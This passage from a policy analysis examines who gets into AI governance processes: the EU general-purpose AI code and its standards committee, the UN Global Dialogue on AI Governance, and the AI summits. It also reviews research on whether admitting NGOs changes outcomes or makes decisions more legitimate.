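The EU took almost the opposite approach to admission when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model developers, businesses that build on their models, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. About 1,000 participants joined. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text, according to Euronews (2025).

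Everyone could comment in working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. But the European Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the groups, saying that developers were the code's "main addressees". *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists these workshops, the working groups and a survey as sources of feedback for the final version.

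A separate workshop can give each participant much more time to speak. If 1,000 participants divide evenly among four working groups, each person has 29 seconds to speak in a two-hour meeting. If 20 developers share a two-hour workshop, each has six minutes, or about 12 times as long. The developers can also answer follow-up questions, which may be more valuable than the extra time.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that developers had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Table.Media's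 *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that in June the two groups also complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest, and said the Commission had not responded to their concerns.

The Commission's justification explains only part of the developers' special access. Developers know what tests their models can undergo, and a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. These are reasons to ask developers detailed questions, but they don't explain why only developers should see a new draft. If a digital rights group learns about a change after the experts have finished, it can't respond to it.

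The most disputed change concerned fundamental rights. Early drafts required developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, made this assessment optional, which civil society groups called a downgrade. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, the drafters argued that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that apply it should answer for human rights violations.

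The final code, published in July 2025, still leaves fundamental rights off the list of risks that every such developer must assess, but it also requires developers to look for other systemic risks from their models, which can include risks to rights. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told IAPP that lawmakers had secured important provisions on rights and developers had obtained important concessions (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

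These changes are consistent with the campaigners' complaint but don't prove it. The drafters' argument about responsibility is reasonable, and independent experts could have reached it without a workshop. Developers also had other ways to apply pressure, including help from the US government, which wrote to the Commission to object to the code. A public record of what developers asked for in each workshop would make it much easier to tell persuasion from pressure. Privileged access did not guarantee cooperation, since Meta refused to sign the final code.

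The AI Act also created a permanent advisory forum, with a different admission rule. The Commission appoints its members from among stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, for two-year terms that it can extend to four. The Act requires a balance between commercial and noncommercial interests, and between small and large companies. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations.

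This is a better guarantee of balance than open sign-up, which lets any interest send as many people as it likes. But the Commission chooses its own advisers, and the test of recognised expertise favours professors over data labellers. The forum can give opinions and must publish a yearly report, but it cannot write rules.

### Technical standards

The three standards organisations have more influence on the detail of the AI Act than the forum's other members do. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate enough for its purpose and that people be able to oversee it. Standards are supposed to turn these requirements into instructions an engineer can follow. A company that complies with an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

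Two of the organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, whose delegations cast the votes. An organisation that wants to take part normally joins the national committee that follows JTC 21 and helps agree a national position. It may also persuade the national body to nominate one of its people to the working groups that write the drafts.

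The EU also funds four European organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. They can attend and comment but not vote. The trade union confederation could speak for data labellers in Berlin, but a union of labellers in Nairobi has no national body in CEN or CENELEC. A joint committee of the global standards organisations ISO and IEC writes AI standards under a similar system, and to take part there the Nairobi union would have to approach the Kenya Bureau of Standards.

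National bodies set their own fees. Britain's BSI charges committee members nothing, while DIN generally asks for a yearly contribution. The experts' time usually costs more than the fee. If an employer pays an expert $300 a day, two days a month on a standard for three years cost it $21,600. A large technology company can treat this as a business expense and may recover it many times over if the standard suits its products.

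The membership of JTC 21 is what one would expect from these costs. *Bias Baked In*, a January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members, of whom 55% (about 79) came from companies or consultancies and 9% (about 13) from civil society. These figures overstate corporate power in one respect, since delegations vote by country and a company can't win a vote by sending more engineers. But the working groups try to settle the wording by consensus, so most disputes never reach a vote, and the number of people who can attend every call matters a great deal.

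Companies have a good claim to many of these seats, because few charities employ people who can judge whether a proposed accuracy test is feasible. Their claim is weaker when a standards body has to decide how much risk to other people is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society but lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A body with more consumer and worker representatives might have asked for minimum criteria. However, management standards usually leave such choices to the organisation, and that convention is enough to explain the lack of minimum criteria here.

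The European work fell well behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups, and a standard that passed its public consultation and first vote could skip the final vote. Like the Council of Europe, they had fewer people do the drafting in the hope of finishing sooner. Outsiders can comment through their national bodies during the consultation, but they may need help to understand a long technical draft, and they usually have to buy the finished standard to see whether their comments changed it.

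### The case for closed drafting

Negotiators have good reasons to want some privacy. Suppose one government would accept strict rules on police face recognition if another dropped its demand for a public register of AI systems. If the first government makes this offer in public, its police unions will attack it before anyone knows what it will get in return. If the offer fails, the government has faced that criticism for nothing, so it may never make the offer. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in 2004 that negotiators who bargain in public also have a reason to posture, because an uncompromising speech shows voters at home that they are loyal.

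This argument applies best to bargaining between governments. It doesn't justify private workshops for one set of interested parties, such as those held for developers during the drafting of the EU code. Independent experts drafted the text, and developers had no concessions to trade with other participants. A developer may have trade secrets to protect, but the experts could hear those in private and publish a summary of everything else.

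Closed drafting also achieved less at the Council of Europe than its supporters hoped. The press was still reporting countries' positions in June 2023. The committee had planned to finish by September 2023 but finished in March 2024, although much of the delay came from the EU, which had no negotiating mandate until November 2022. An open drafting group might have taken even longer, but there is no good way to know.

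Publishing drafts would answer much of the objection to closed sessions without revealing every negotiating offer. After each private session, the chair could publish the new text, mark the disputed passages, and explain each change, all without naming countries. Observers could then show the draft to their members and lawyers. The Council of Europe's chair promised observers drafts and reasons, so this proposal would mainly add publication and a guaranteed comment period.

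The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists plenaries 40 to 144 days apart from February 2023 to March 2024. If new drafts had come out within a week after each plenary, observers could have had three weeks to comment, and governments at least 12 days to read the comments before the next meeting.

Publication doesn't fully replace being in the room. Someone who hears a delegate object to a clause can immediately suggest a narrower one, while a written comment may arrive after governments have made a deal that nobody wants to reopen. An AI forum could therefore admit a few silent observers, chosen by the constituencies, who agree not to reveal which country said what. They could brief their constituencies on the arguments, and the chair could pause the session to ask them about a proposal's likely effect. Governments that fear leaks might still refuse, but they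 could test the arrangement on less sensitive chapters first.

Private meetings with companies need a stricter rule. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table*, published in September 2026, proposes that forums define companies' access, responsibilities and accountability in advance. In its survey of 32 private-sector actors, the largest group of respondents thought stronger mandatory accountability would benefit both their organisations and the public. The sample is too small to represent business in general, but it suggests that some companies would accept more disclosure.

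An AI forum could publish a list of every meeting between drafters and outside groups, with a short note of what each group asked for. Everyone admitted would receive new drafts at the same time. If developers got their own workshop, workers and people subject to automated decisions would get one of the same length, early enough for the drafters to use what they heard.

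## Admission to the UN Global Dialogue and the AI summits

Governments drafted no text at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, so there were no drafting talks from which to exclude civil society. They will seek agreement around the second session, in New York in May 2027. The resolution that created the Dialogue does not settle who may attend either session.

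The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, establishes a Dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". It doesn't define "relevant" or name anyone to decide who qualifies. It doesn't require consultative status, and it gives governments no right to object to an applicant. A group that Russia or India would block elsewhere therefore might be admitted, but no group has a right to attend or to appeal against a refusal. The organisers decide again for each session, so Global Partners Digital advises groups not to assume they will be admitted to one session because they attended the last.

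### How the drafts changed

Early in the negotiations, seven organisations and three researchers called the references to "relevant stakeholders" ambiguous and asked for a structured role for civil society, in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). Governments kept the phrase but changed much of the text around it. The Global Digital Compact in the table is the 2024 UN agreement in which governments promised the Dialogue.

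| Version (2025) | Stakeholders at the Dialogue | Who chooses the scientific panel | What governments would agree on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft, March | Dialogue "open to" them | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, Assembly elects 40 advisers | Nothing |
| First revision, May | Thematic discussions explicitly multistakeholder; consulted on the summary | A committee, half chosen by governments and half by the Secretary-General | A declaration |
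| Second revision, June | One multistakeholder plenary; no consultation on the summary | Secretary-General proposes 40 names, Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the Compact's 2027 review |
| Third revision, June | As before | As before | A resolution |
| Fourth revision | As before, but may endorse the declaration | As before | A declaration |
| Final text, August | As before, without the right to endorse | As before | "Common understandings" |

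The first revision, summarised in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), was the most favourable to outside groups. The second, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, removed most of those gains. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called it a "clear regression" that reduced outside groups' role to a single plenary segment. This assessment was too pessimistic, because the revision did not exclude them from the thematic discussions. In Geneva, a government and a stakeholder co-chaired each of the four discussions. However, the organisers chose that format, and future organisers don't have to repeat it.

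Global Partners Digital also reported that the G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, could not support the draft and wanted member states to have primacy. A more precise promise to stakeholders might therefore have prevented the resolution from being adopted by consensus.

Outside groups may have won one change. The zero draft described the Dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". ICC (2025) feared this would mean separate discussions for governments and for everyone else, and the human rights groups disliked the phrase too. The final wording is almost exactly what ICC proposed, but ICC had borrowed it from the Compact, so governments may have returned to it on their own.

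### Getting into Geneva

The organisers of the Geneva session asked for little paperwork. According to the UN registration page, an NGO, university or company had to upload a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by its head or the relevant department, and a copy of each delegate's passport or identity card. Individuals could not register without an organisation. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives the deadline as 25 June, 11 days before the session opened.

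A union of data labellers in Nairobi could have produced these documents in an afternoon, since it needed no government certificate, financial statement or two-year history. Data Workers United could have applied in the week it launched.

But a front group could also supply a letterhead, and the required documents did not show who funded an applicant. Admission therefore depended heavily on the organisers, who had to review and confirm every registration. The page gives no criteria for this review. Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, calls the session a "closed meeting" for people the organisers had reviewed beforehand, although anyone could watch it online. It is hard to judge how open the session was without knowing how many applicants the organisers turned away.

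Companies used the same route as charities, whereas the climate convention admits companies only through their associations. The page sorted participants into government, private sector, academia and "Others", which presumably included NGOs. Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) had asked the UN to distinguish civil society from other "non-state stakeholders", which differ in power and access. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked in its submission for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

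The UN also helped selected people from developing countries with the cost of attending. Its *FAQ* lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry, and two German foundations tied to political parties, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The Dialogue's secretariat chose the recipients after a global call. But the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* required a separate application to the foundation, which suggests that the foundation had a say in whom it funded. The fellowship was for leaders and experts in AI governance and related fields, so a data labeller with no record of campaigning would have struggled to get one.

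### Who came

The published attendance figures differ. The second row gives the attendance that Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and one of the two co-chairs, reported to a meeting on 8 July, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The third row comes from an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

| Source | Participants | Countries | Organisations |
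| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN's FAQ | Over 3,000 | 163 | More than 1,000 |
| Tammsaar | 2,200 | Over 100 | 1,800 |
| EJIL: Talk! | More than 4,200 | Nearly 170 | Not given |

EJIL: Talk! cites the UN's FAQ for its total, so the UN may have revised its figure later. The difference in the number of organisations is harder to explain. If 1,800 organisations sent 2,200 people, at least 1,400 organisations sent only one person. On the official figures, the average delegation had two or three people. An organiser setting quotas for the next session would need to know which figures are right.

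Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes all 193 member states as taking part together, but the official count does not include 30 of them. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) discusses the absence of the United States, whose companies build many of the leading models.

The UN's headline figures don't break down participants by region or type of organisation, and "stakeholder entities" covers companies and universities as well as NGOs. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent the largest share of the 1,532 written submissions and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. That is a much better balance than at the climate talks, although about three-quarters of the world's people live on those two continents. Sending a submission also costs far less than going to Geneva, so the people who attended may have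 been quite different from those who made submissions.

The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) does give a breakdown of attendance at a side meeting the following day. Of the 180 participants, 70 came from civil society and 17 from industry. But civil society groups helped to organise that meeting, so these figures are weak evidence of who attended the Dialogue.

The other co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, acknowledged at the 8 July meeting that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. The organisers had asked for little more than a letter, so cost, language or lack of information probably kept these groups away more than the written admission rule did.

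### What 32 organisations asked for

Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a list of requests that 32 organisations sent to the co-chairs in April 2026. The table groups the requests and compares them with what happened. Much of the evidence comes from the UN's FAQ and from Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions wrote after the session. Some of the 32 organisations belong to those coalitions, so the critical judgements come partly from groups that made the requests.

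| Request | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Follow earlier UN commitments and guidelines on participation | Too general to check |
| Appoint a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs | No such role in the UN's account of who ran the session |
| Give nongovernmental groups at least half the time, with real exchanges | Stakeholders co-chaired the thematic discussions, but the coalitions found little direct exchange with governments |
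| Share out speaking slots and side events fairly | 59 side events; several groups reported no chance to engage |
| Put all information on one website, in many languages | The website exists; López still blamed language for some absences |
| Help groups pay for travel and internet access | Travel support for selected people |
| Send out documents at least seven working days ahead | Draft themes came out three months ahead; speakers later asked for more notice of changes to panels |
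| Publish written submissions | Done |
| Consult groups before the session | Thematic, regional and online consultations |
| Write a balanced summary and explain how contributions were used | Summary published in September; in August it was still unclear how suggestions would count |
| Pass the results to other UN bodies | They feed into the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Let people contribute from a distance | Online broadcast; the coalitions still wanted a way for absent groups to contribute |
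| Include women, young people and other underrepresented groups | The coalitions and López both found gaps |
| Protect participants from reprisals | The FAQ describes no such measures |
| Choose venues that everyone can reach safely | The Assembly had already chosen New York for 2027 |

The organisers did best on publishing information and collecting opinions, which took no speaking time from governments. The request for half the time would have been the hardest to grant, and it would have helped fewer groups than it seems. If each of the four thematic discussions lasted three hours, and nongovernmental speakers got half of that in three-minute turns, 120 could speak, or fewer than one in eight of the 1,000 organisations. Most would still need somebody to speak for them, and the Dialogue would need a fair way to choose that person.

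The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at a Delhi law university, proposed quotas for civil society and academic organisations, and a standing advisory group with members from different sectors. Quotas would prevent companies from taking most of the places, but would not ensure that affected people got the places reserved for civil society.

The 32 signatories are mostly digital rights, media and community internet groups, many of them from developing countries. None is a data workers' organisation, and the letter's examples of excluded groups include women, girls and young people but not workers. The coalitions' July report did name workers. IHRB, a human rights and business institute, had also argued in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that labour and affected communities should shape the outcomes and not merely observe them. But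 participants at the 8 July meeting listed labour among the topics missing from the Dialogue, so admitting "civil society" did not by itself put the labellers' concerns on the agenda.

### Which values needed nongovernmental speakers

EJIL: Talk! compared governments' statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the one from the G77 and China. Statements by Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building also left out human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Delegates at a meeting of governments alone would therefore have heard about human rights from only some governments.

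Governments may care about things their statements leave out. The G77's statement omits something that at least one member, Uruguay, cares about. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is largely about human rights. Joint statements tend to contain only what everyone can accept, and short ones leave out a lot.

The written submissions show a clearer difference. According to IT-Online (2026), only governments put capacity-building first. *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) adds that most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first. Either side alone would therefore have given the agenda a different emphasis. A forum that listened only to nongovernmental groups might have neglected poorer countries' need for computing power and trained staff.

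Some nongovernmental speakers also questioned assumptions that many governments shared. In a speech to the multistakeholder plenary, Raman Jit Singh Chima reminded delegates that AI development is not inevitable (APC, 2026). Delegations that had come to ask for more access to AI had little reason to make that point. The five coalitions brought up exploitative working conditions, mineral mining, and bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance.

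The co-chairs' conclusions included some of these concerns. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence: AI's benefits and risks, the gaps between countries, human rights (particularly the protection of children), and international cooperation. None of the four mentions working conditions, environmental damage or bans.

Admission can't explain every gap in what the Dialogue covered. Aneja and Gupta complain that it largely ignored AI in warfare, but the Assembly had limited it to non-military uses. They also complain that it largely ignored domestic surveillance, which the Assembly's resolution does not exclude. Civil society groups were present and wanted to discuss surveillance, so admitting them was not enough to get the subject much attention.

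### Why New York matters more

The Geneva co-chairs wrote their own conclusions in a summary, which the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes as 18 pages long. The summary did not need governments' approval, so the co-chairs could record a concern even if only NGOs had raised it.

Under resolution 79/325, the New York co-chairs must also hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the Compact's review at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. A government that dislikes a phrase on human rights can then refuse to agree to it, and groups that want to keep the phrase will need to learn of the objection quickly and persuade another government to defend it.

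Governments revised this paragraph several times. The third revision, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), provided for a resolution on AI governance. The fourth, in a later document of the same title, provided for a declaration that stakeholders could also endorse. The final text only requires the co-chairs to take stakeholders' contributions into account. Stakeholders lost little when the right to endorse was dropped, since they could only have accepted or rejected a finished declaration. Still, if hundreds of NGOs had publicly refused to sign, they would have embarrassed the governments that wrote it.

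The resolution leaves open whether observers may attend the consultations. It also sets no dates for them, so governments could do much of the bargaining weeks before or after the two-day session. A Nairobi union that had saved for a trip in May might arrive after the main decisions had been made.

On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the session will take place on 3 and 4 May, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology. The UN will publish the registration rules later.

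In the April 2025 letter, groups asked for every session to be held somewhere safer and more inclusive than New York, such as Geneva, but the Assembly moved only the first. Delegates will need American visas for the New York session, and NGOs with consultative status may find it easier than other groups to get into UN buildings. The organisers could limit these drawbacks by keeping the simple Geneva letter and publishing the rules in January. They should also announce the dates of the consultations and let admitted groups comment on each draft, including groups that cannot travel.

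### Experts chosen as individuals

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. More than 2,600 people answered the Secretary-General's open call for candidates. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

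Members must have outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the list must be balanced by region and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. These requirements are much stricter than the Dialogue's nomination letter, which makes sense because the panel's members write the report that everyone else discusses.

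Governments kept more control over the panel than some of them had proposed. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the second revision removed the independent appointment committee. The zero draft had invited nominations from stakeholders, while the final text provides for "due consideration" only of nominations from member states. NGOs can still encourage someone to answer an open call, but a labeller is unlikely to meet the expertise requirement.

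Experts may raise affected people's concerns anyway. Aneja and Gupta found that the panel's preliminary report covered two longstanding civil society complaints, the concentration of power in a few companies and AI's effects on human rights, but seldom made clear who was responsible for the harm. Participants on 8 July criticised the report for leading with AI's opportunities and paying too little attention to harms in particular places. People who have lived with those harms could have told the panel about them, and the resolution allows the panel to consult outside experts informally.

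### Summits run by their hosts

The host government of each AI summit decides whom to admit. France invited the participants in the main sessions of the Paris summit in February 2025. Before the summit, its partners ran a public consultation that drew more than 10,000 people and about 200 organisations. India let the public register for the exhibition and many sessions of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 but kept the leaders' meetings for invited guests. Civil society and academic groups held their own discussions during that summit. A large public programme lets many more people attend but gives them no access to the officials settling the declaration.

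Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. A Swiss foreign ministry official told the 8 July meeting that it planned to involve civil society, academics and industry from the outset, and to strengthen representation from developing countries. It would do both by connecting existing communities instead of creating new ones. This should save time and money, but the best-connected groups will probably hear about the summit first. The organisers would have to search deliberately to find a network as new as Data Workers United.

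Campaigners for a "Citizens' Track" want to reach people who belong to no organisation. They hope to support hundreds of community assemblies around the world and feed the results into the next Dialogue and the Geneva summit. Labellers who cannot safely form a union could take part in an assembly near their homes. But somebody would have to choose the places, recruit the participants and summarise what they said, and neither forum has a duty to respond.

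China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a headquarters in Shanghai. The action plan it released at the same time encourages companies, research institutes and other groups to take part in AI governance but contains no rule for admitting them. If only governments can become members, everyone else's access will depend on the observer rule those governments adopt. A labellers' union would need to know who can apply, who decides and whether a single member can object.

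## Checking whether admission changes outcomes

If a union gets into the New York talks in May 2027 and a sentence it wanted later appears in the "common understandings", it will take some of the credit, though governments might have written the sentence anyway. To find out whether admission made a difference, somebody has to estimate what the text would have contained without the union.

*NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) criticizes earlier writers for mostly taking NGOs' influence for granted. It proposes a stricter definition, under which an NGO has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes negotiators' behaviour. Neither attending a meeting nor getting the desired result is enough.

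### Four ways to measure influence

The easiest method is to compare a group's demands with the final text. Suppose the text meets six of a labellers' union's ten demands, but five of the six were already in the first draft. The union can have added at most one, though it may have helped to keep the other five in. It is similarly unclear whether civil society groups were responsible for the impact assessments in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The method can also understate influence, because a group that got none of its demands may have prevented something worse.

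*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that NGOs have lost much of the influence over AI policy that they seemed to have in late 2022. Its examples include a bill that California's governor vetoed after heavy lobbying by technology companies. The companies could have won even if NGOs had as much influence as before, so the veto alone doesn't show that NGOs lost influence.

Interviews can reveal why a delegate changed position, which official documents rarely record. But delegates may not want to admit that a lobbyist persuaded them, and campaigners may overstate their influence because their donors want to hear about successes. Surveys reach far more groups, but they usually rely on each group's opinion of its own influence.

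The most convincing method is to trace a phrase back through dated drafts to find who proposed it first. But two people can have the same idea, or copy it from the same place, as governments and the International Chamber of Commerce may have done with the description of the UN's AI Dialogue. Tracing also favours groups whose lawyers can draft a clause, because if a labeller's testimony persuades a delegate to write one, only the delegate will appear in the record as its source.

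Betsill and Corell therefore recommend combining several methods and kinds of evidence. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001) applied their framework to two treaties and found that NGOs had more influence on the UN's desertification convention than on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. This approach takes a lot of work for each treaty, so it can't easily cover hundreds of organisations.

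### What studies of many organisations found

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) surveyed NGOs involved in the UN, its environment programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. Of the 900 NGOs approached in 2011 and 2012, 423 completed the questionnaire. Respondents rated their organisation's impact on policy from 1 to 10, and its opportunities for involvement from none to many.

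The researchers then compared groups that were similar in staff numbers, alliances and campaigning. Those with many opportunities rated their influence higher than those with none, by 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the environment programme and 3.6 at the three regional bodies. At the UN, groups that very commonly supplied expertise and reported the views of the people affected also rated their influence 2.3 points higher than groups that did neither.

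These results are weaker evidence of admission's effect than they look. The same person usually rated both access and influence, so an optimist would rate both highly. Influence may also lead to access, since officials invite people they already listen to. The researchers checked for some kinds of bias. NGOs that depend on membership fees might be expected to boast, but they did not rate themselves higher than others, and 19 interviews with UN and government officials gave no sign that one type of group was exaggerating more than another. But these checks can't detect exaggeration common to all types of group.

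The survey also counted informal opportunities as access, and only 46 of the 423 respondents had no accreditation. It therefore provides better evidence of what groups can do once admitted than of the value of admission.

Among groups that had already become involved in an international body, the only ones in the sample, the number of staff made no consistent difference to influence. About half of the organisations that declined the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part. Money could matter a great deal to whether a small union gets through the earlier stages of admission and still seem unimportant among the groups that did.

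Another difficulty is that governments choose which meetings to open. In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (2014), Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues coded the written access rules of 298 bodies in 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010. They scored each rule by how much it let outsiders do and how many groups could qualify, then adjusted the scores for how permanent and legally secure the access was.

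Openness rose strongly after 1990, but 86 bodies, including the executive board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), were still completely closed in 2010. Bodies that monitor and enforce states' commitments were the most open, and decision-making bodies the least. By subject, human rights bodies were the most open, and finance and security bodies the least. The researchers attribute this pattern mainly to governments' need for outside help, the number of democracies among their members, and states' concern for their sovereignty.

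If governments tend to admit NGOs where they need help and have little to lose, NGOs will seem more influential in open bodies even if access itself has no effect. A fair test would compare open and closed bodies that deal with equally sensitive subjects.

The sample includes only organisations with at least one permanent body, so it would exclude the likes of the AI summit series. Squatrito and Sommerer, in *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics*, have since begun to study whether informal groupings of governments admit outsiders. Their work may be more relevant to AI, since the G7 and the summits are informal groupings.

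### Who comes when the door opens

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has let interest groups attend its ministerial conferences since 1996. Hanegraaff, Beyers and Braun (2011), in *Open the door to more of the same?*, traced 1,992 organisations that attended or were eligible to attend the first seven conferences. They concluded that the WTO had not attracted a more diverse range of interests.

Two of the seven conferences took place in Geneva, so comparing them removes the effect of location:

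| Share of groups | Geneva 1998 | Geneva 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business associations | 31% | 33% |
| NGOs | 37% | 39% |
| Trade unions | 17% | 13% |
| From developed countries | 74% | 53% |
| From the least developed countries | 7% | 17% |
| Agriculture, as a share of economic interests | 33% | 42% |

The mix of businesses, NGOs and unions hardly changed, and farming interests took a larger share. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic about geography, because the number of groups from the least developed countries grew from about nine to about 70. The 2009 figures do, however, include some groups that were eligible to attend but may not have done so.

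Hanegraaff and colleagues also found that few organisations kept coming back. One reason may be that attending gave them little access, since the WTO issued them the same kind of badge as journalists and kept them out of the negotiations. The study is good evidence of who attends when a forum opens its conference but keeps its drafting closed, though not of who would attend if groups could sit in on the drafting.

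### Whose views survive AI consultations

Recent research on AI has mostly studied national consultations, which anyone can answer without accreditation. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three of them. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, the United States about AI models that anyone can download, and Colombia about its national plan for AI.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
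| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions | 510 (447 public) | 326 | 73 |
| Time to reply | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Share from NGOs | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| Account of how the government used comments | Report linking concerns to planned measures | Report mentioning the consultation but not its effect | Plan said to be "improved", without showing the changes |

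Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy in response to public comments. That is harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group after comments called for specialised oversight. They also criticise all three for hearing from less than 1% of the population, but 1% of Americans would be more than three million people, and a government could learn more from a few hundred well-chosen comments than from three million identical ones. The better criticism is that nobody outside the government in the United States or Colombia could tell which comments had mattered.

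Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied a larger sample of 2,664 comments on 40 American AI consultations in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They counted the sources each comment cited, because companies might overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. If companies have captured American AI regulation, they probably haven't done it by putting more evidence in their public comments.

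But the study leaves out most ordinary people. The researchers removed 10,452 short submissions, about 80% of them from individuals, because such comments seldom contain much substance. A one-paragraph comment from a labeller about the job would have been excluded. The study also doesn't follow comments through to the final rules.

Even when a regulator cites a comment, the comment may have had little effect on the rule. Love, cited by Tran and colleagues, analyzed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule against a legal challenge. Counting citations would therefore exaggerate those groups' influence in particular.

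*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) comes closer to a useful record. Its expert group published a draft, received more than 60 submissions and explained how the final version used them. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions. The group had promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so readers can see that feedback changed the report but not who gave it.

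The same gap affects the debate about the EU's code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) repeats the criticism that the process favoured industry. Both may well be right, but nobody can measure the effect without a record of what each participant asked for.

### Whether people accept decisions more readily

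Admission might also make the public more willing to accept a decision, whatever its content. Researchers test this in survey experiments by randomly giving people different descriptions of how a decision was made and comparing their reactions.

*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three such experiments on climate policy. People favoured involving environmental NGOs and scientific institutions, but not business. They also reacted more to changes than to existing arrangements. Support for the process fell when governments excluded civil society groups and rose when governments added them. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) suggests that governments could build support for ambitious climate policies by involving civil society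 more.

Later experiments also covered economic and security organisations, and found that people care about both procedures and results. If so, admitting NGOs may make an unpopular decision slightly more acceptable, but is unlikely to make people accept it.

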